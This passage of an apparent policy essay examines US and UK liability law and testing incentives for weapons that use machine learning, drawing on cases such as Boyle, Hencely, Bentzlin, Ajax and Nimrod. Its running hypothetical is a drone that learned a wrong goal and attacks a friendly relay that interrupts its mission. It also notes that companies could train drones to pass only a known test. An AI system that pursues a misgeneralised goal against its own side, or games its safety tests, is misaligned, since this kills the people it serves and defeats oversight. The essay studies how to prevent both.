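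This litigation concerns the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier and will not settle whether Claude is safe enough for weapons. But Amodei's public statement that frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons is a useful test of what counts as a warning under *Boyle*. If the Pentagon put such a model in a weapon anyway, it could hardly deny knowing the model might be unreliable. However, officials would not learn from such a general statement about a particular behaviour, such as a tendency to attack whatever interrupts a mission. If engineers had seen that behaviour in tests and not disclosed it, the company would probably fail the third condition despite its public warnings.

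Families could also quote the statement against a company that went on to sell the model for weapons, to show that the company knew the risk. A supplier with serious doubts therefore has a legal as well as an ethical reason to restrict how the customer uses its product.

The Boyle Court worried that a warning might disrupt a contract. Anthropic lost far more than one contract, but its terms went beyond a warning and would have stopped the Pentagon from making its own decision about the risk. The record does not show that the Pentagon would have punished a company that disclosed a danger and left the choice to the customer, but other suppliers may still hesitate to disclose dangers.

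### The Bagram bombing case

Apart from *Boyle*, manufacturers long had a second defence, that courts should not hear injury claims arising from combat at all. On 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of this defence by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*.

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative wearing a suicide vest, walked towards a race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off the bomb. It killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, whose skull was fractured. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

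Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company. The military had urged contractors to hire Afghans and had cleared Nayeb for employment, knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But it required Fluor to escort him outside his work site and keep him in constant view. The Army's investigators held Fluor primarily responsible. They found that the company had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need, which he used to build the bomb, and had lost track of him for nearly an hour on the day of the attack.

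Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts threw out the case. They reasoned that the Federal Tort Claims Act's exception for combatant activities also implied a bar on suits against contractors working under military command in wartime, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, found no basis for barring the suit. The Act's exception protects the government and does not mention contractors. The lower courts' test "sweeps too broadly", because the exception exists to protect military decisions and Hencely was challenging Fluor's failure to follow them. Any wartime bar could apply only to conduct that was in effect "the military's own conduct or decision". Thomas also rejected the argument that the Constitution's grant of war powers to the federal government bars such suits. The Court had held military officers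 personally liable in 1804 and 1852 for property they seized during hostilities.

Justice Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh. He thought state law had no place in decisions about security in a war zone. Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, so a jury might judge a wartime policy, with commanders giving evidence and lawyers demanding sensitive documents. Since nobody could sue the military, Fluor might also have to pay for the military's share of the fault. The court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, because South Carolina courts normally use the law of the place where an injury happened.

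#### What the ruling means for weapon makers

In *Hencely*, the Court let the claim go forward without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent. Fluor sold services, whereas a drone maker sells equipment, and Thomas noted that *Boyle* did not squarely govern the case. The three-part defence for equipment therefore survives. Thomas's comments on *Boyle* still help families, because he described it as allowing a suit over the contractor's method when the government asked for a result without saying how to achieve it. The programme office bought the drone in almost exactly this way. But the Court did not need this point to decide a case about services, so lower courts might give it less weight in a case about weapons.

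The ruling also leaves open what counts as the military's own conduct. Launching a drone at enemy radars and putting a relay on a ridge clearly count, but scoring simulated flights to train the drone, in a company's offices years earlier, seems not to. The relay crew's families would therefore sue over the training, and the company would try to make the case about the launch.

The families would also have no official finding that the contractor had broken its instructions, and such a finding helped Hencely. If military investigators blamed the battalion commander, the company would build its defence around their report.

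Contractors' lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), Robert Wagman says the decision "does not change anything" and that contractors can still claim immunity in some cases. Alex Sarria calls the new standard unworkable because the military often asks contractors for help without telling them how to provide it. His complaint applies especially well to weapons that use machine learning, because they are designed to learn their methods in training rather than have them specified.

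Congress could still change the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options including restoring a broad wartime bar or limiting protection to contractors that followed specific orders. A bar of this kind already protects contractors that test atomic weapons.

### How much survives of two earlier cases

Two older cases dealt directly with weapons. The first arose after the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the companies behind the ship's computerised Aegis air-defence system, alleging that design defects had contributed to the mistake. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), reasoning that in wartime neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people against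 whom the military directs force.

This reasoning does not fit the relay crew, because nobody in authority directed force against them. The *Koohi* court remarked that Aegis may have existed partly to protect American service members, which suggests that its makers might owe them a duty. *Hencely* does not mention *Koohi*. *Koohi*'s narrow rule about people the military targets may survive, although a court would now have to ask whether a software defect was the Navy's own decision.

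The second case, *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), is much closer. On 29 January 1991, during the Gulf War, a Maverick missile from an American A-10 aircraft hit a US Marine Corps vehicle near the Kuwaiti border and killed six Marines. Their families claimed that a manufacturing defect had sent the missile off course. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the case for several independent reasons.

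One of the judge's grounds was that state law cannot govern injuries in combat, whoever is at fault. He extended *Koohi* from enemies to American soldiers, who "necessarily assume the risk of death". He feared that liability would make manufacturers too cautious when troops needed weapons quickly, and thought the government could discipline suppliers by ending their contracts. After *Hencely*, this blanket rule is very unlikely to survive.

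The judge also held that the contractor defence covers manufacturing defects in advanced weapons that have no civilian counterpart. That holding is also hard to justify now, because a missile with a manufacturing defect is not the missile the government ordered. His underlying concern that a trial would reveal how the weapon works still matters, because the government can still assert secrecy directly.

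### Secrets and political questions

The state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. A court may dismiss the whole case if, without that evidence, the families cannot prove their claim or the company cannot fairly defend itself. In *Bentzlin*, the government claimed the privilege over information about the missile's capabilities, the A-10's tactics and the rules for opening fire, and over the missile's test and evaluation plan, which the families had requested. The judge accepted the claim without examining the secret material.

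The relay-station families would need similar documents. The scoring formula and the simulator would show why the drone attacked, and the trial records would show what nobody had tested. The government could plausibly object that an enemy who knew what attracts the drone could lure it away or turn it against its owners. This danger would be greatest while the drone remained in service.

The judge in *Bentzlin* contrasted the missile with a standard military truck, whose design is no secret. A cheap drone made from commercial parts falls between the two. The government might release details of the airframe but keep the network secret, and the claim is about the network. As a compromise, experts with security clearances could run agreed tests and report only whether the drone attacked the relay. A judge would have to decide whether that was fair to both sides, and the government might still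 object.

The privilege does not always end a case. Bloomberg Law reports that CACI, a contractor accused of involvement in torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, argued unsuccessfully that secrecy had denied it a fair trial.

The company could also argue that the case raises a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. The *Koohi* judges rejected this argument, partly because damages claims do not require a court to run military operations. The *Bentzlin* judge accepted it, distinguishing soldiers from civilians because the president commands soldiers. In Hencely's case, the appeals court rejected the argument because the claim did not yet seem to require judging military decisions. The relay-station families would have the best chance if they confined their claim to the company's training and testing.

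### Proving that a learned system is defective

A claim that survives all these objections still needs proof. The missile that killed the Marines had been destroyed, and the judge said their families did not have "one scintilla of evidence" against its maker. The families apparently planned to prove a defect by ruling out other causes, which would have meant examining the pilot's orders and the missile's vulnerability to jamming.

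A drone controlled by a trained neural network can leave better evidence, because experts can replay the attack if the army has kept the network. If a lawsuit reaches the exchange of evidence, the families would also be able to demand the company's training records, which military investigators may only be able to request.

However, a claimant must show more than that the drone attacked the relay. In the United States, a product generally has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable danger. It has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is then usually liable no matter how careful it was. Experts could investigate both kinds of defect by training more drones.

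Suppose they use the company's original formula and simulator to train 20 new networks, each with different random starting settings, and fly each one over the ridge in simulation. If 18 attack the relay, the design is clearly at fault. If only one does, the design usually produces safe drones and the army may have received a bad copy, which supports a claim of faulty manufacture. The families could allege negligence either way, because a careful company would have tested each network before delivery.

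To show a better design, the experts could add friendly relays to the simulator, deduct points for destroying them and train another 20 networks. If none attacks a relay and all still destroy radars, the families can show the jury an inexpensive alternative. The company might answer that the revised drones are slower to attack when they encounter real jammers and so destroy fewer radars. That would be a fair point, since the army might accept some danger to its own troops for a drone that survives enemy jamming, but the company never gave the programme office that choice.

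The company would probably also argue that nobody could have predicted this goal. That is harder to believe because published experiments had demonstrated goal misgeneralisation by 2021. The families would need to show that a careful developer would have checked what the drone did when something friendly interrupted it.

### Who pays in the end

If the manufacturer loses, it cannot recover the damages from the government, even if the government was mostly at fault. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Stencel Aero Engineering Corp. v. United States* (1977). Captain John Donham was permanently injured in 1973 when his fighter's ejection system malfunctioned. He received a pension of about $1,500 a month and sued the government and Stencel, which made the system, for $2.5 million. Stencel blamed faulty government specifications and parts, and asked the government to reimburse any damages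 Stencel had to pay.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Stencel's claim for reimbursement by seven votes to two. It reasoned that *Feres* barred Donham's own claim against the government, and that letting Stencel recover the same money would have admitted that claim "at the back door". A trial of Stencel's claim would also have examined military decisions as closely as a trial of Donham's. Justice Marshall pointed out in dissent that Stencel could have sought reimbursement if the ejected seat had hit a civilian's house. In a 1983 case involving Lockheed, the Court held that the federal workers' compensation law did not bar a similar claim over a civilian government employee. A company's share of the cost can therefore depend on whether the victim was a service member or a civilian.

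In the relay-station case, the programme office and the battalion both contributed to the deaths. But in a state that makes each wrongdoer liable for the full loss, the company might still have to pay all the damages.

The Court thought this fair because Stencel could have allowed for the risk when it negotiated its contract. After *Hencely*, David Panzer, another contractors' lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that companies may ask the government to promise reimbursement, and will otherwise have to charge more if insurance does not cover the risk. A 1958 law already lets the Pentagon make such promises for unusually hazardous work. Several kinds of contract term could shift the risk of a learned weapon:

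| Contract term | Effect on the company | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Government promises reimbursement | Taxpayers cover the damages | The company has less money at stake in finding a wrong goal |
| Higher price or insurance | The company can afford to pay claims | Insurers may struggle to price a failure nobody has measured |
| Officials approve the scoring formula and simulator | Strengthens the *Boyle* defence | Protects only against dangers that officials considered or the company disclosed |
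| Use only in conditions covered by trials | The company can argue that the army misused the drone | Works as a safety measure only if commanders know about it |

None of these terms can waive the soldiers' own claims, because the soldiers are not parties to the contract. Only the limit on use might also have saved the crew, if the army had copied it into the drone's manual.

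## Whether the rules give anyone reason to test

The prospect of charges, lawsuits and inquiries after a death could make people test more carefully beforehand. Whether it does depends on how likely each person is to face a penalty, how heavy it would be and how much the test costs. A simple model combines these factors, starting from the assumption that people care only about penalties, although most people care about other things too.

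### A model of the decision

Someone who cares only about penalties will pay for a test when

*r* × *a* × *S* > *C*

Here *r* is how much the test lowers the chance of an incident, and *a* is the chance that this person will be held accountable if an incident happens. *S* is the size of the penalty, and *C* is the cost of the test, including any delay.

Suppose a test would cut the chance of an incident from 3% to 1%, so *r* is 0.02. If the penalty is 100 and the person has a 5% chance of facing it after an incident (*a*), the test reduces their expected penalty by 0.02 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.1. If the burden of testing is 1 on the same scale, the test isn't worth it to them. If they were certain to face the penalty, the reduction would be 2 and they would run the test. They break even when *a* is 50%. A heavier penalty could make up for a low *a*, but at 5% it would have to exceed 1,000, and a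 penalty such as losing a career can't be made ten times heavier.

The table applies the model to the relay-station case, with a penalty of 100 and a cost of 1 for everyone. The numbers are invented, but they roughly reflect who could have arranged a test and who usually faces consequences after friendly fire.

| Actor | Power over the test | *r* | *a* | Saving from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
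| Company | Could add a friendly relay to its simulator | 0.02 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Programme office | Could demand the test before accepting the drone | 0.02 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Reviewing lawyer | Could ask about the scoring, but not order a trial | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Battalion commander | Could ask about the trials, but had no simulator | 0.001 | 60% | 0.06 |
| Operator | None | 0 | 30% | 0 |

None of the parties in the table would save enough to justify the test. The company and the programme office have the power to test, but the commander and the operator are the most exposed to discipline. Someone with both the programme office's power and the commander's exposure would save 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2, and would order the test.

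The programme office's exposure is low partly because its staff change jobs often. In Britain, defence officials in such posts typically stay two to three years, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), so whoever approves a test plan has often left by the time the weapon fails. The company is more exposed since *Hencely* made it easier to sue contractors, but families must still overcome the contractor defence and official secrecy.

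A cheaper test would help. If it cost 0.1, the company would run it, though the programme office still would not ask for it.

#### When it is safer not to know

A test also produces knowledge, and the law is much harder on people who knew about a danger. Suppose an official who orders no test has a 5% chance of having to answer for an incident if one occurs. The official's expected penalty is 0.03 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.15. If the official orders the test and fixes most of the problem, the chance of an incident falls from 3% to 1%. But a report now shows that the official knew of the danger, so the chance of having to answer for an incident rises to, say, 50%, and the expected penalty rises to 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5.

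The test has cut the risk to soldiers by two-thirds and more than tripled the official's expected penalty. An official who cared only about penalties would refuse the test even if it were free. English manslaughter law and the American contractor defence both create some of this incentive not to test, because each can protect people who never learned of the danger.

Penalising the failure to test would reverse the result. If officials who skipped the test had an 80% chance of having to answer for an incident, and those who ran it and acted on it had a 20% chance, the expected penalties would be 2.4 and 0.2, so the test would be worth more than twice its cost.

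### Why an army might test anyway

Armies have good reasons to test weapons even if nobody ever faces a legal penalty. Most of the loss from civilian deaths falls on people outside the army, but when a weapon kills the army's own soldiers, the army loses trained people and equipment, and the survivors may refuse to use the weapon again. If such an incident costs the army 200, a test that costs 1 and lowers the chance of the incident by 0.02 saves the army 4 on average.

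The model also leaves out professional duty. Officers learn to put their soldiers' safety before their own comfort, and most engineers would be horrified if their drone killed the people it was meant to help. Self-interest and duty probably account for most of the safety testing that armies do now, since people rarely face penalties for testing too little.

However, a programme manager deciding whether to test has a budget and a deadline, and might feel only a small part of the army's loss. If that part is 5%, the loss shrinks from 200 to 10 and the test is worth only 0.2 to the manager. Self-interest also motivates testing only for dangers that people believe in. A manager who is sure that the drone attacks only radars will see no benefit in the test, however much the army stands to lose.

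#### The Ajax vehicle

The record of the British Army's Ajax armoured vehicle shows in unusual detail how a ministry treated a known danger to its own soldiers. Ajax has a human crew and the danger was noise and vibration, so the case is evidence about institutions, not about learned goals.

The manufacturer, General Dynamics, supplied a calculator that estimated how long crews could safely stay in a moving vehicle. In January 2020 the Ministry of Defence's own scientists warned that it might underestimate noise and vibration. The next month the commander of the trials unit advised against starting the trials and called relying on the company's unverified data "unethical". The unit later accepted extra precautions, and the trials began in March. In July soldiers started reporting symptoms. In September naval medical scientists suggested lowering the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour,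 but nobody did.

The ministry stopped the Ajax vehicles from moving in November 2020, 23 months after its first safety notice about the vibration. It allowed trials to resume in February 2021 and stopped them again in June. By December it had counted 310 people exposed to the noise and vibration. Seventeen were still under specialist care, and four had been discharged from service, some for reasons related to hearing loss. The review could not establish that Ajax was the cause.

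Both sides of the argument can use this record. The trials commander objected without any threat of punishment, as a conscientious officer would, and the army discovered the problem before taking the vehicle to war. But the people who recognised the danger could not redesign the vehicle, and those who could have insisted on a redesign wanted to keep the programme moving, trusted the company's calculator and kept asking for more data.

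The same thing happened again five years later. In November 2025 the ministry declared Ajax ready for its first operational use. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the minister responsible, Luke Pollard, had asked five senior officials and officers about its safety the day before and received false reassurance. Later that month, more than 30 soldiers reported symptoms during an exercise.

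Jonathan Simcock, an engineering specialist, published a review of the programme on 30 November 2026. He found many of the shortcomings that *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) had identified, even though the programme's leaders had all since been replaced. Simcock took this as a sign that the causes were "cultural and systemic". If so, punishing the people in charge would do little good, because their successors would face the same pressures.

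#### Fixed before or after the deaths

In several other cases, armed forces knew of a problem but dealt with it properly only after people had died. Tests before 2003 had shown that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, and Australian army testers had judged a helmet display unsafe before the Taipan helicopter crash.

These cases are a biased sample, because governments hold inquiries after deaths but rarely when a fault is fixed before it kills anyone. The US Army's Bradley troop carrier is a counterexample, though it took pressure from outside the Army to get it tested. In the 1980s critics pressed the Army to fire real weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. Congress made such live-fire tests compulsory, and the Army added protection before the vehicle went to war in 1991.

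The evidence therefore cannot show how often self-interest fails to make a military protect its own soldiers, only that a military can leave them exposed for years to a danger they can hear and feel. A drone with the wrong goal may kill someone without any such warning.

### What weakens the reasons to test

A tight schedule increases the burden of testing. In 2014 the British ministry agreed to start manufacturing Ajax before development was finished, partly to secure £600 million in savings and a £125 million discount. Development then fell behind, but the manufacturing schedule stayed the same. Any further pause for testing would have disrupted production and training as well as the trials. In the model, if delay raises the burden of a test from 1 to 3, even someone certain to answer for an incident will skip the test, because it would spare them only 2. Cutting test staff, as the Pentagon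 has done, also increases the burden, because the remaining testers take longer.

Secrecy lowers the chance that careless officials will be held accountable for leaving out a test. Armies have legitimate reasons to keep test records from an enemy, but a victim's family that cannot see those records cannot tell which official was responsible.

Optimistic reports make the test look less useful. The safety case for the Nimrod, the aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, was a written argument that the aircraft was safe to fly. It was flawed, although it had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. In a passage of the Nimrod Review reprinted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The Independent reported that he also found that the contractor,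 BAE Systems, had "deliberately" not told the ministry the scale of the hazard. Meanwhile, the part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, according to *The Nimrod Review*.

*UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns about Ajax from ministers. Simcock instead cited optimism, poor communication and a failure to listen. This is a serious problem for efforts to improve testing through heavier penalties, because leaders who sincerely believe a vehicle is safe do not expect to be punished.

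Investigators can also reduce the pressure on designers by blaming users. A general told MPs that an Army investigation into the 2025 injuries had found no inherent fault with Ajax, and that soldiers had not operated and maintained it within its specification (LBC). But Simcock found many faults in its design and construction quality. If the Army's explanation had been the only one, the company and the procurement officials would have had little reason to change anything.

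#### Penalties that keep people quiet

The threat of punishment can also stop people from reporting problems. Suppose the relay-station operator had once seen the drone turn towards a friendly relay and stopped it. If reporting this was likely to lead to questions about the operator's own handling of the drone, the operator might keep quiet, and the next battalion would not hear about the incident.

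The Ajax trials show how much information can go missing. By November 2020 the Army's central reporting office had received only 12 reports of noise and vibration incidents. The trials unit's spreadsheet listed 75 events that had caused symptoms or possible injury between June 2020 and June 2021. The different periods are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Minutes of the programme's safety panel from the winter of 2019–20 mention twisted ankles and trapped fingers, but no injuries from noise or vibration.

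In its review, the ministry mainly blamed the lack of a single effective reporting system and gave no evidence that soldiers feared punishment. Social pressure may have played a part. According to Sky News, a former commander of the trials unit found it daunting to raise the alarm, especially because the Army badly needed new armoured vehicles.

### Giving one person the risk

Britain's main attempt to make it more likely that someone is held accountable is the system of duty holders introduced after the Nimrod Review. These named officers must keep risks to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including the one on duty holders (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). The first guidance for aviation duty holders explained their legal accountability (FlightGlobal).

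There are three levels of duty holder. In the Ajax trials, the unit's commander was the lowest, the Army's director of capability was above him, and the head of the Army was at the top. A duty holder who cannot make a risk tolerable is supposed to pass it to the one above.

Ajax exposed two weaknesses in this arrangement. First, the trials commander raised his objection through the ordinary chain of command but did not formally send it to the next duty holder, who said he first heard of the problem about seven months later. Second, the duty holders were responsible for using the vehicle, while a separate procurement agency and the manufacturer were responsible for designing it safely. The relay-station case had the same mismatch, since the commander carried most of the exposure while the programme office had most of the power. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA external audit panel report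 annex* shows that, two years into the aviation reforms, officials still needed to clarify what duty holders and the organisations supporting them owed each other.

A better rule for weapons that use machine learning would let the duty holder refuse a weapon until the programme office had provided the results of specified tests. The duty holder could then be expected to ask for those results, and the programme office would have a reason to pay for the tests.

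It is hard to tell how well the system has worked. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) rates safety in the air force as moderate, the second-highest of four grades, and in the Army, the Navy and the main procurement agency as limited, the third. That fits the view that the Nimrod reforms helped, since they started in aviation. But the regulator also certifies new aircraft independently, which it did not do for new land vehicles such as Ajax, so the air force's higher rating may not be due to duty holders.

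The same report records two confirmed safety-related deaths of service personnel in the year to March 2026, slightly fewer than in each of the two previous years. These are too few to show much about the quality of the system. The regulator complains that staff still mistake committees and "expressions of confidence" for control of a risk. When the ministry breaks safety law, the civilian Health and Safety Executive can censure it but not prosecute it, so the penalty for the department as a whole stays small.

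#### Records of who decided

Preserved records would also make it more likely that the right person is held accountable. Bo and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon's digital logs and audits could help investigators trace harm to particular people, though they caution that nobody yet understands well how this would work in practice.

A drone's log would show that it had attacked the relay, but not who had decided against testing it near one. The ministry would need a log of human decisions for that. The Ajax review recommended a similar record for expert advice, covering how the procurement agency considered it, who did so and what they did next. For the relay-station drone, such a record might show that a named official had read about the attacks on jammers and seen no need for further trials.

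People who know they are leaving a record may write less down or avoid asking for advice. Requiring an entry for every standard test, including those not run, would make gaps in the record easier to notice.

### Taking the choice away

An independent test authority changes the model more directly, because the decision no longer rests with someone who has to meet the delivery date. It can also find things the programme's own staff would miss, which increases *r*.

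British military aviation has such an authority. In the year to March 2026, it halted all crewed flying at one air force unit because of safety problems. It also gave another part of the forces a special clearance to test and field new small drones quickly, according to the Defence Safety Authority. The clearance partly answers the objection that independent approval always causes delay.

However, independence does not guarantee that anyone will act. On 4 May 2020, two months before the first soldiers reported symptoms, the Defence Safety Authority produced a report titled "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX". It withdrew the report three days later because of concerns about the quality of the evidence and a lack of consultation. Those criticisms may have been fair, but Ajax did turn out to have serious safety problems.

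Another limit is the shortage of qualified people, which the regulator considers the biggest obstacle to safer defence. Few of those people are likely to understand reinforcement learning. RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded from Ajax that a government that runs down its own expertise has to rely on companies' claims. In the relay-station case, an authority that could not read the scoring formula would have to trust the company's summary of it.

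#### A compulsory test for wrong goals

A government could instead require certain tests by law and leave the existing organisations to run them. For a weapon whose behaviour is learned, testers would have to put a friendly source of orders within its reach, interrupt its mission, record what it did, and send the results to a named official and to every commander who might use the weapon. Officials could no longer protect themselves by not finding out how the weapon behaves. In the United States, they would also find it harder to defend a skipped test in court as a policy choice.

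The law on live-fire testing is an encouraging precedent, but a weapon that uses machine learning is harder to test by rule. It is easy to see whether a Bradley burns when a rocket hits it, but a drone might pass the required test and still attack something the rule did not mention. If companies knew which relay the testers would use, they could train their drones to spare that relay and little else. The rule should therefore specify the kind of situation and let independent testers choose the details without telling the company.

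Compulsory tests can also turn into paperwork. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* reports a discussion of British safety regulation in which participants worried that effort was shifting from achieving safety to demonstrating it, though none argued for less regulation. The Nimrod safety case is an extreme example. Haddon-Cave later said in a speech, Judiciary UK's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that outsourcing it had produced a large amount of paperwork describing the aircraft as safe when it "manifestly was not". In 2026 the Defence Safety Authority found some of the Army's safety management "overly checklist-driven".

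Testing is less likely to be a formality if the tester has to hand over a recording of the drone's behaviour along with the conclusion. A second team could then review the recording and dispute the conclusion.

### Making somebody pay

Another approach is to charge the programme office automatically whenever its weapon harms friendly forces. Families would receive compensation from the programme's own budget without proving fault. If each incident cost the programme 60, a test that lowered the chance of an incident by 0.02 would save 0.02 × 1 × 60 = 1.2, enough to justify a test costing 1. The charge would be the same whether or not officials had known of the danger, so they would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

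Workers' compensation in the United States is the closest civilian model, because many employers pay higher premiums if more of their workers get hurt. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi found evidence that the system had reduced deaths at work. But a programme manager, unlike a private employer, does not keep the money saved, and may have left before the programme is charged. The government might also increase the programme's budget to cover the charge. No military appears to have tried charging a weapons programme in this way.

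Ajax shows how weak budget pressure can be. When Simcock's review appeared, the ministry raised the programme's approved budget by £2.2 billion, to more than £8 billion for 589 vehicles. Most of the increase was for support that the ministry had always planned to buy, so it would be unfair to call it a reward for failure. Pollard also said that the new support arrangements would reward General Dynamics for reliability and quality, and not just for keeping spare parts in stock. If that works, it would give the company a continuing reason to find faults. But neither the company nor the programme lost its funding. The heaviest known consequence fell on the officer responsible for the programme, who left the role in January 2026 after a review found that staff had raised problems that never reached ministers (Markson (2026), in *‘Angry is an understatement’*).

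#### Strict liability and war torts

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for harm its weapon caused even if it had been careful. In the earlier table, raising the company's chance of paying from 10% to 60% would raise what it saves by testing from 0.2 to 1.2, so it would run the test. As with the automatic charge, the company would not benefit from ignorance.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, treat strict liability for those who deploy AI agents as an open question. They warn of the main objection, that it could deter people from using agents at all if nobody can manage or insure the risk. For an army at war, losing access to a useful weapon could lead to more deaths than the liability rule prevents. A cap on damages would reduce that danger, as would a discount for companies that had passed independent tests.

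Blycha and colleagues also argue that an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk, so whoever deploys the agent cannot use that unpredictability as an excuse. Under ordinary negligence law, this argument would help the relay-station families by weakening the defence that nobody could have predicted an attack on a relay, although a court would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable.

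In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war for which no individual may be criminally responsible. She had autonomous weapons in mind, because such a weapon might destroy a village without anyone intending it or acting recklessly. Her proposal would fill a gap for civilians, but it would not cover the relay crew, because accidentally killing healthy soldiers on one's own side does not violate the laws of war. States could extend it to any death an autonomous weapon causes, but they would then be agreeing to pay for accidents among allied troops, which NATO members have mostly agreed not to do.

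### Sharing incidents among allies

If several allies buy the same drone, sharing a report of a near miss in one army can prevent deaths in another. Shared reports also make tests more useful, because testers know what to look for. An army told that a drone had turned towards a friendly relay could try to reproduce the event in a simulator within days.

Bo and colleagues recommend that states exchange information about how they review weapons, train their forces and investigate harmful incidents. That is easier than sharing details of the incidents, which may reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Companies would also object to competitors reading about their failures.

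Civil aviation has partly overcome the fear of reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others can report safety problems. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly. NASA is easier to trust because it does not enforce the rules. A military equivalent would also need to separate the people who receive reports from those who impose discipline.

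Allies could also share the test without sharing the weapon's details. A description such as "friendly relay within reach, abort order awaiting confirmation" would let each army test its own drones in that situation without revealing whose drone had failed or how to make it fail again.
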